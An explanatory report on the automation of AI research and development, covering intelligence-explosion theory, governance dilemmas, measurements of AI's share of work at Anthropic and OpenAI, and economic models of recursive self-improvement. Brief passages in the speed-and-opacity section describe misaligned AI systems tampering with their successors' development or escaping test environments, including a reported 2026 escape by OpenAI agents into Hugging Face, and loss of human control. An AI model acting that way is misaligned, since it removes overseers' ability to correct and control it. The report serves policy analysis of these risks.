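# Governing AI development that moves faster than people can understand it

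## What is the problem, and why do speed and opacity make each other worse?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now use their own models for much of the programming and some of the experimenting that goes into the next model. The research and engineering that produces new AI systems is usually called AI R&D. If AI systems come to do most of it, new systems could arrive much faster than they do today, while fewer people understand how they were made. Executives, auditors and governments would then have less time to make decisions about systems they understand less well. Even researchers who urge governments to prepare for such a speedup say it is uncertain.

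### How companies build a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with research scientists guessing what might make it better, such as a different mix of training text or a change in how the network passes information along. They design small experiments to test these guesses, because full-size attempts cost too much to run often. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs and assemble the data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D roughly along these lines. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society.

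When the small experiments point to a good recipe, the company commits many chips to a training run. A neural network starts as billions of arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Such a run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). The model then attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks, an automatic check marks the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

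Developers don't write an AI model's behaviour line by line, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do. They look for useful abilities, dangerous ones such as skill at cyberattacks, and faults such as cheating on a task. They then release the model to customers, often after using it inside the company. Outsiders may know little about this internal deployment.

AI systems now take part in much of this process. Toner and colleagues saw some of the clearest value in writing and debugging code. AI systems also filter training data and grade other models' answers. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. Choosing a research direction looks like the hardest part to hand over. By the companies' own count, the AI share of the work has risen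 steeply in 2026, but that doesn't mean the work as a whole has become faster.

### Good's machine and three terms to keep apart

The statistician I. J. Good named the central idea, the "intelligence explosion." In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected the resulting explosion to leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." But his optimism depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

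Good's argument shows, at most, that one machine could build a better one. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the step Good left implicit, that the second machine builds a third, and so on. The argument doesn't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Good also started from a machine that beats people at everything, whereas today's systems are taking over AI R&D task by task and still fail at some tasks. So it helps to have separate words for the stages.

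*AI R&D automation* is the share of AI R&D that AI systems do themselves, with varying amounts of human supervision. Some of it exists already. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors with little human input. An *intelligence explosion* is an acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

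Much of AI development can be automated without recursive self-improvement. If models write every line of code but people still decide what to try and judge the results, the project can move only as fast as those people work.

Recursive self-improvement need not produce an explosion. If each AI system builds a modestly better successor, and every round takes a year because training and testing take a year, the systems keep improving but the improvements come no closer together. If instead the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months, however many rounds there are. Ord shows that growth without limit in a finite time requires rounds that shrink in this way, and cannot happen with rounds of fixed length, no matter how quickly the improvements grow.

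No real process would run that far, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips have a top speed. But an intelligence explosion in the sense used here requires much less. A few rounds of very large improvements might be enough to fit years of progress into months. Chan and colleagues focus on a version driven by better software alone, because a company can use an improved AI system in its research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

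### Two older problems in governing technology

Regulators of any new technology can face Collingridge's dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change while it is young, but that nobody at that stage knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Later the harms are plain, but by then businesses and customers have adapted to the technology. As Collingridge wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

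The pacing problem is the simpler complaint that technology changes faster than law. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes wrote that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma have different remedies, though some writers treat the second as a restatement of the first. Faster lawmaking would help a legislature that already knows what it wants to forbid, but it would do little for a regulator who does not yet know what the danger is.

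Past outcomes have been better than either idea suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, covers about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and describes much of it as a success. Governments made car manufacturers cut pollution, though only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. The one large failure at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero, even though Collingridge thought nuclear power was the strongest case of his dilemma.

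These successes depended on conditions that frontier AI only partly shares. Air pollution was manageable partly because scientists understood what came out of the exhaust pipe even when the engine was new. The chain from cause to harm was less simple in nuclear power and civil aviation, but both had competent operators, several layers of backup, a limited number of sites or highly standardised designs, and enough stability for people to learn from small failures before a large one. Only a few companies train the leading AI models, but the technology lacks that stability. An engineer who has learned how last year's model fails cannot assume that next year's will fail in the same way. Late regulation also succeeds only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible, and people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about whether AI meets that condition.

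Collingridge himself still proposed ways to control technology. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, managing how entrenched a technology becomes and making experts less dogmatic. They stress his preference for decisions that people can correct later, but such decisions are only useful if somebody notices the mistake in time to correct it.

### How speed and opacity feed each other

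Toner and colleagues name two ways that automating AI R&D could increase the risks of AI. People would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to deal with its results. Each of these problems makes the other worse.

Faster development leaves less time to examine each model. Suppose a safety team needs two months to examine a model properly. If a new model appears every six months, the team finishes early enough for its findings to shape the next one. If a new model appears every month, the company already has two newer ones when the team reports, and the report may describe a system that hardly anyone still uses. The team can shorten its tests, skip some models, or let AI systems do the testing, but all three options leave people with less firsthand knowledge of the models.

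Opacity also speeds up development, because human understanding is slow. A researcher who stops to understand why an AI system changed the training code delays the project. Skipping that step makes the work faster, so a company in a race has a reason to skip it. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as rapidly as they can, even if those developers dislike the effects. They think the likely result is research with fewer outputs that people can read, and less time to read them.

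Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI R&D could lose both the opportunity and the skill to find and fix problems. An engineer who has only approved an AI system's design for a training system may be less likely to know where it breaks than one who has built such a system by hand. If the company later decides to slow down and check its systems, few of its staff may still know how.

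More decisions then depend on trust. A manager who once asked the person who ran the experiment now reads one AI system's summary of tests that another ran. This can work well if both systems are reliable, but Chan and colleagues regard the reliable use of AI for oversight as an unsolved problem. An error in the grading can carry over into the next model. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could tamper with the development of its successor or escape its test environment. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs in 2026 when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

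Outsiders can see even less. If research inside a company accelerates, its best internal system may get further ahead of the best one it sells, so academics and regulators would be studying a system well behind the company's best. Toner and colleagues describe a possible case in which an enormous acceleration happens in secret and outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world. People might then have to make many decisions at once. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that speeds up research in general to present people with hard-to-reverse choices in rapid succession, on matters from new weapons to the moral standing of digital beings. They argue that people cannot leave all of those choices to future AI systems.

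The argument is open to challenge, because none of this follows from speed alone. Ord worries that AI capabilities may pull ahead of safety research, of deliberation inside the company and of society's ability to understand and respond. If AI sped up all of these equally, the two months of testing in the example would shrink too, and much of the difficulty would go away. Chan and colleagues accept that something like this could happen in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine against it, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one recipient at a time.

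### The September 2026 warning

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026, and its 22 authors drew much of the attention. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose early work underlies modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Most of the others are university researchers or work at policy institutes. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported for the news site The Next Web that the group wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

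The paper reviews existing evidence, including some AI companies' figures about themselves, roughly calculates how fast progress could accelerate, and proposes policies. It contains no new experiments. Some of its authors are company scientists who can see the automation first-hand, but their employers have a large stake in how governments respond.

The authors think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits years sooner, but they describe three risks. First, dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks and disruption of the labour market could arrive faster than society can adapt. Second, people could lose oversight of AI systems and then control over them, which in the extreme case could lead to human extinction. Third, a state, a company or one branch of a government could get so far ahead that the others could no longer check its power.

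Their policy priorities correspond only loosely to these risks. They say governments should first find out how far automation has gone inside frontier developers, through required reporting and independent auditors. Governments should then develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, including by limiting its pace and verifying that rivals keep to an agreement. Governments should also prepare society with emergency plans, defences against misuse and safeguards on their own use of AI.

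The main doubt comes from the authors themselves, who call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to set one off, although newer systems are probably getting closer. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, summed up their position for Axios as "far from certain". Each further advance might take more effort than the last. Computing power or data might run short, some tasks might be hard to automate, and long training runs might limit the pace whatever else improves.

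New evidence may not settle the question in time, either. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected rapid acceleration and those who expected a plateau could each explain away facts that seemed to favour the other side. When AI systems master another research task, the first group sees a step towards full automation, while the second sees only that another easy task has been done and the hard ones remain. The participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible, and that the possibility justifies preparing now.

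## How much of AI research do AI systems already do, and has progress sped up?

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI systems write most of the new code. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, programs that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor, and these agents now run for more hours than the researchers work. It is harder to tell whether the models improve any faster as a result. The best outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. But METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

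### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic's most quoted figure is Claude's share of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared software. Anthropic put that share at over 80% in May 2026, and The Next Web used the figure in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Before February 2025 the share was a few per cent. The Decoder, another news site, put it above 90% in its headline on the same announcement. The share doesn't measure research progress, because a long stretch of routine testing code adds more to it than a ten-line fix to the training method.

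A broader measure followed in September, the share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude "leads." It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the August figure in Engadget. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude may also have helped with some of the other 74%. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude overrates its own part, the measure is too high, and a new rating model could change the measure even if the research stayed the same.

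Anthropic has also tested its models' research judgement by comparing the next step a person chose during a research session with the step a model proposed, according to the news site gentic.news. The best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But picking a next step is a much smaller decision than picking a problem, and people still seem to be better at picking problems and noticing dead ends.

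OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that by mid-August its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. The research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, which may produce more or less than a person does in eight hours.

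Agents' success rates also rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, although OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

Some of OpenAI's evidence is anecdotal. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not be the main reason. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these counts.

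### What outside tests can measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. A model that solves nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any of the twenty-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of two hours.

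The time horizon METR measured rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later reported doubling times closer to four months.

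METR has too few long tasks to measure the time horizons of the most capable models precisely. To measure a time horizon of 40 hours, it would need many tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails, and such tasks are expensive to build and to time. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could report only "at least 16 hours," and it calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A later model might be far better than Mythos Preview or only slightly better, and the time horizon could not show which. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

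Critics also object to using human time as the unit. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long doubted companies' claims about language models, argued in 2025 that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) partly supports this. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that it does rise roughly that way over most of the range, but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The chart therefore exaggerates the early gains, but this flat stretch doesn't account for the recent ones, because the leading models had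 passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

The human times are uncertain too, since METR has only a few attempts at some tasks and no successful attempt at others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times for every task were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The claim that horizons double every few months is therefore safer than the claim that a given model can do 12 hours of work. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could distort the doubling time as well.

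Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index so that its measure doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its data up to September 2026 give about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on the index therefore sped up once, in 2024, and then stayed roughly steady while AI took over much of the coding. The lack of a second acceleration counts against the view that automation has already transformed AI research.

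All these measures lean towards tasks whose answers a computer can check, which leaves out much of research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried to test research itself in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

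Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had spent months on the questions, may have preferred their own way of answering them. But the graders knew the subject well, whereas the overworked reviewers who judge AI-written papers at conferences often disagree widely. The papers were also unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Both companies have since released stronger models.

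### Faster coding and faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Yet *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." In September, the company put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in the system card it released with Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

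The two sets of figures are consistent. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 40 are spent writing code and 60 are spent choosing what to test, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 4 days and the whole project takes 64, which is about 1.6 times as fast (100 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.56).

Better coding tools add little from there. If coding became a hundred times faster, the project would still take 60.4 days, and with instant coding it would take 60, a speed-up of 1.67. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. But if AI also cut the other 60 days to 40, the project would take 44 days, a speed-up of about 2.3. The Next Web reported that the constraint at Anthropic had already moved to people's review of Claude's code.

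The example assumes a fixed mix of work, but real teams change theirs. When code becomes faster to write, researchers write more of it, and some of the extra code is of little use, which makes the eightfold figure misleading. They can also use code to replace slower work, which can lift the true speed-up above 1.6. For instance, they might build a tool that sorts experimental results they used to read one by one.

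Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the net effect with standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output will not double the pace of progress if their experiments have to wait for the same number of chips.

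Employees' own estimates are higher still. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview roughly quadrupled output, gentic.news reported. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They came partly from informal Slack polls, people answered with little effort, and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers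 to such questions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment avoids this problem by measuring how fast the models improve, rather than relying on what staff believe about their own work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

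The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

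Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would mean that some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor comparison. The first explanation resembles Todd's earlier suggestion in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after scores jumped in spring 2026, that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might just have caught up.

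Unreleased models may explain part of the difference from Epoch's steady trend. Mowshowitz accepts that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument harder to sustain. METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 that Anthropic had given in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR's includes these newer models.

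Todd also suggested that Anthropic might have brought progress forward with an unusually large increase in training compute, the computing power used to make a model. METR is confident that this doesn't explain the acceleration over the year, because compute growth did not speed up. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

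That guess brings METR close to Anthropic's own position. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8. That is short of a doubling, but the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The private version of Anthropic's August risk report was less firm than the public one. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but called a figure above 2 plausible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible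 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

Readers can check little of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. That judgement is somewhat more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and shifted their view in response to the evidence.

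METR says it may overstate the acceleration if it has given too little weight to causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. The index also leans towards tasks that are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. But METR may also understate the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

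### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the best-known measurements mislead because real work is messier than any benchmark. Testers need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, he says, so they end up with unusually tidy ones. Influential forecasts extend the benchmark trends to predict that AI systems will complete tasks worth years of human work by 2027. Naam compares these forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. It also fell far behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI takeoff, and the gap is widening.

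This is a strong objection to reading a 12-hour time horizon as the ability to replace a researcher for 12 hours. It fits well with OpenAI's finding that people had to step in during most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and with the work of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents could build everything but not answer the question.

Usage data are also biased, however, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI reports that they now delegate longer and higher-level ones. If they give a better agent vaguer work, its success rate at a given task length can stay the same even though the agent has improved. METR's evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, but Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

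Naam's data also measure whether agents can work alone, while METR's findings concern how much AI speeds up research. An agent that needs two corrections during an afternoon's task has failed to work alone, but the researcher may still finish by evening something that used to take three days. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from this kind of assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Naam's data are therefore weak evidence against the claim that the pace at Anthropic has doubled. They are stronger evidence against the claim that recursive self-improvement is close, because recursive self-improvement depends on long, poorly specified work. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

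## Could automated research make AI progress many times faster?

Automated research could speed up AI progress in two ways. AI systems could add so much research labour that progress jumps to a higher speed, and each improvement could then bring the next one sooner. The jump requires only a large number of AI systems that can do research well, but continued acceleration requires AI to improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Nobody has measured whether it would, because no company has completely automated its research. Economists have instead modelled this feedback loop using data from research done by people.

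### The loop as an equation

The usual starting point is a formula for innovation in general, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by how little computing a task needs, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly good ideas run out. If β is 1, once the software's quality has doubled, the same researchers improve it half as fast in percentage terms.

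As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI systems do it on a fixed number of chips, L grows with A, because software that needs half the computing lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio r is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

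Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.2. Each doubling of software quality takes about 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, so twice as many researchers need 1.35 times as long. The table shows both cases, starting with a first doubling that takes 30 days.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
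|---|---|---|
| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.78 times | 2.69 times |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 0.89 times | 1.35 times |
| Length of the first five doublings, in days | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 |
| Time until software is 32 times as good | about 4 months | about 10 months |

If the r = 1.2 column continued indefinitely, quality would become infinite after about nine months, so the formula must stop applying before then. Ord gets the same dividing line in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, though he uses r to mean 1 + λ − β. He points out that A here measures how many AI researchers the chips can run, not how intelligent each one is, so the formula describes a "labour explosion." He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

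### A jump can come without an explosion

In the r = 0.7 column, progress eventually slows, but the first year is very fast because research labour jumps at the start. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains where that labour would come from. Training a frontier model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company with enough chips to train the model could afterwards use them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years many millions.

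Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. They roughly estimate that full automation might cut that to a month or two. But they note that if an early AI researcher needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The speedup would then come later, as better software reduced the computing power each copy needed.

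Software could improve a great deal even if its progress slows over time. If it starts by doubling every month and r is 0.7, the pace falls to one doubling every six months after about 14 months. By then the software is 64 times as good as at the start, compared with about five times as good if it had doubled every six months throughout. Whether r is above 1 therefore matters less for the first year than the debate about it might suggest.

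### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improved in the past with how fast the effort behind it grew. Forethought uses a median improvement of 28% a year for algorithms in general and growth of about 7% a year in the computing workforce, which gives an r of around 4. It cautions that this figure is especially uncertain because it relies on American job and degree numbers, which are a poor stand-in for research effort.

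Eth and Davidson's best evidence comes from Epoch AI's study of image recognition, which estimates r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Language models matter most here, but they had only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch for these, which suggested that r is at least as high as for image recognition.

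They then raise their estimate of r for two reasons. Combining better training with other gains, such as tools that let a model work through a problem in steps, might increase r by up to a factor of two. Efficiency figures also leave out new abilities, which might plausibly add another factor of two. Their best guess is therefore between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing.

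The range for r, from 0.5 to 2, includes both columns of the table, and the adjustments that produced it are judgements rather than measurements. According to the paper, an explosion in software is "at least decently likely" after full automation, though nobody can be confident either way. Whatever r is today, it must eventually fall to zero as software nears the physical limits of the hardware. But there is no reason, according to the paper, to think those limits lie just above human ability.

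Chan and colleagues estimated in a September 2026 paper that, if nothing obstructed the loop, progress could be ten times faster after about a year and a half. Like Forethought, they stress in their summary that copying AI systems could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now do frontier research. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Eth and Davidson are among the paper's 22 authors.

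Under the simple formula, such a figure depends heavily on r. Suppose software initially doubles every six months, AI does all the research, and there is no initial jump. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 16 months if r is 2 and after almost four years if r is 1.2, but never if r is below 1. Reaching that speed in a year and a half requires an r of about 1.8, close to the top of Forethought's range for fixed hardware, although a large initial jump would allow a lower value.

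### Chips for experiments

Bottlenecks are likely, and the one economists discuss most is computing power. Researchers test ideas by training trial models, which takes many chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If such a company had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to run experiments.

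How bad that would be depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the Cunningham paper, tried to find out from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

Forethought offers several replies. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With abundant AI labour, a company could check every experiment for bugs in advance and stop the unpromising ones early. It could also concentrate on improvements that need few experiments, such as better prompts.

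These replies work well for ideas that behave the same way at every model size, but less well for ideas that researchers can only test on a model near full size. If such a test takes a tenth of the company's chips, it still takes a tenth after the software has improved.

### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

Past software progress may have depended on growing hardware in another way, because some of the best ideas help little without a lot of computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms made the main phase of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones.

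Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. Under this formula, a million AI researchers could produce brilliant designs that would be no use until someone built more data centres.

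Another possible explanation for the same history is that companies expected to have far more chips every year, so their researchers looked for ideas that would work well with more chips. If the supply stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for ideas suited to the chips they had. The data don't show whether other kinds of ideas are scarce or researchers seldom looked for them, which is a large part of why Forethought's range for r is so wide.

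The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI helps pay for this growth, since better models bring in revenue and investment that buy more chips and data. Economists call this an economic feedback loop, and it could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. It is slower than the software loop because factories and power stations take time to build. It could also weaken if money or electricity runs short or the public objects. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects.

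### Training time and data

A new model also has to be trained, which can take months. If every generation needed a three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year, however many AI researchers worked on each design.

Eth and Davidson reply that companies can choose how long a training run lasts. If a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient, the company could use a threefold gain to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. It would have good reason to do this in a fast-moving race, because a model that took two months to train might be out of date by the time it was finished. AI systems might also improve existing models through shorter rounds of further training. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

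That is reasonable for the first few rounds. But shortening the run each time uses up gains that could have gone into capability, and testing and repairs also take time. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end once developers can't shorten the loop any further. Even so, a 20-day loop could repeat about 18 times in a year, which might be enough to fit several years of progress into one.

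Data could run short too. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, including better filtering of web text and costly collections of tasks for later training. Companies can probably make the gain from filtering only once. But Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch found that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they already have. If so, a data shortage would matter less.

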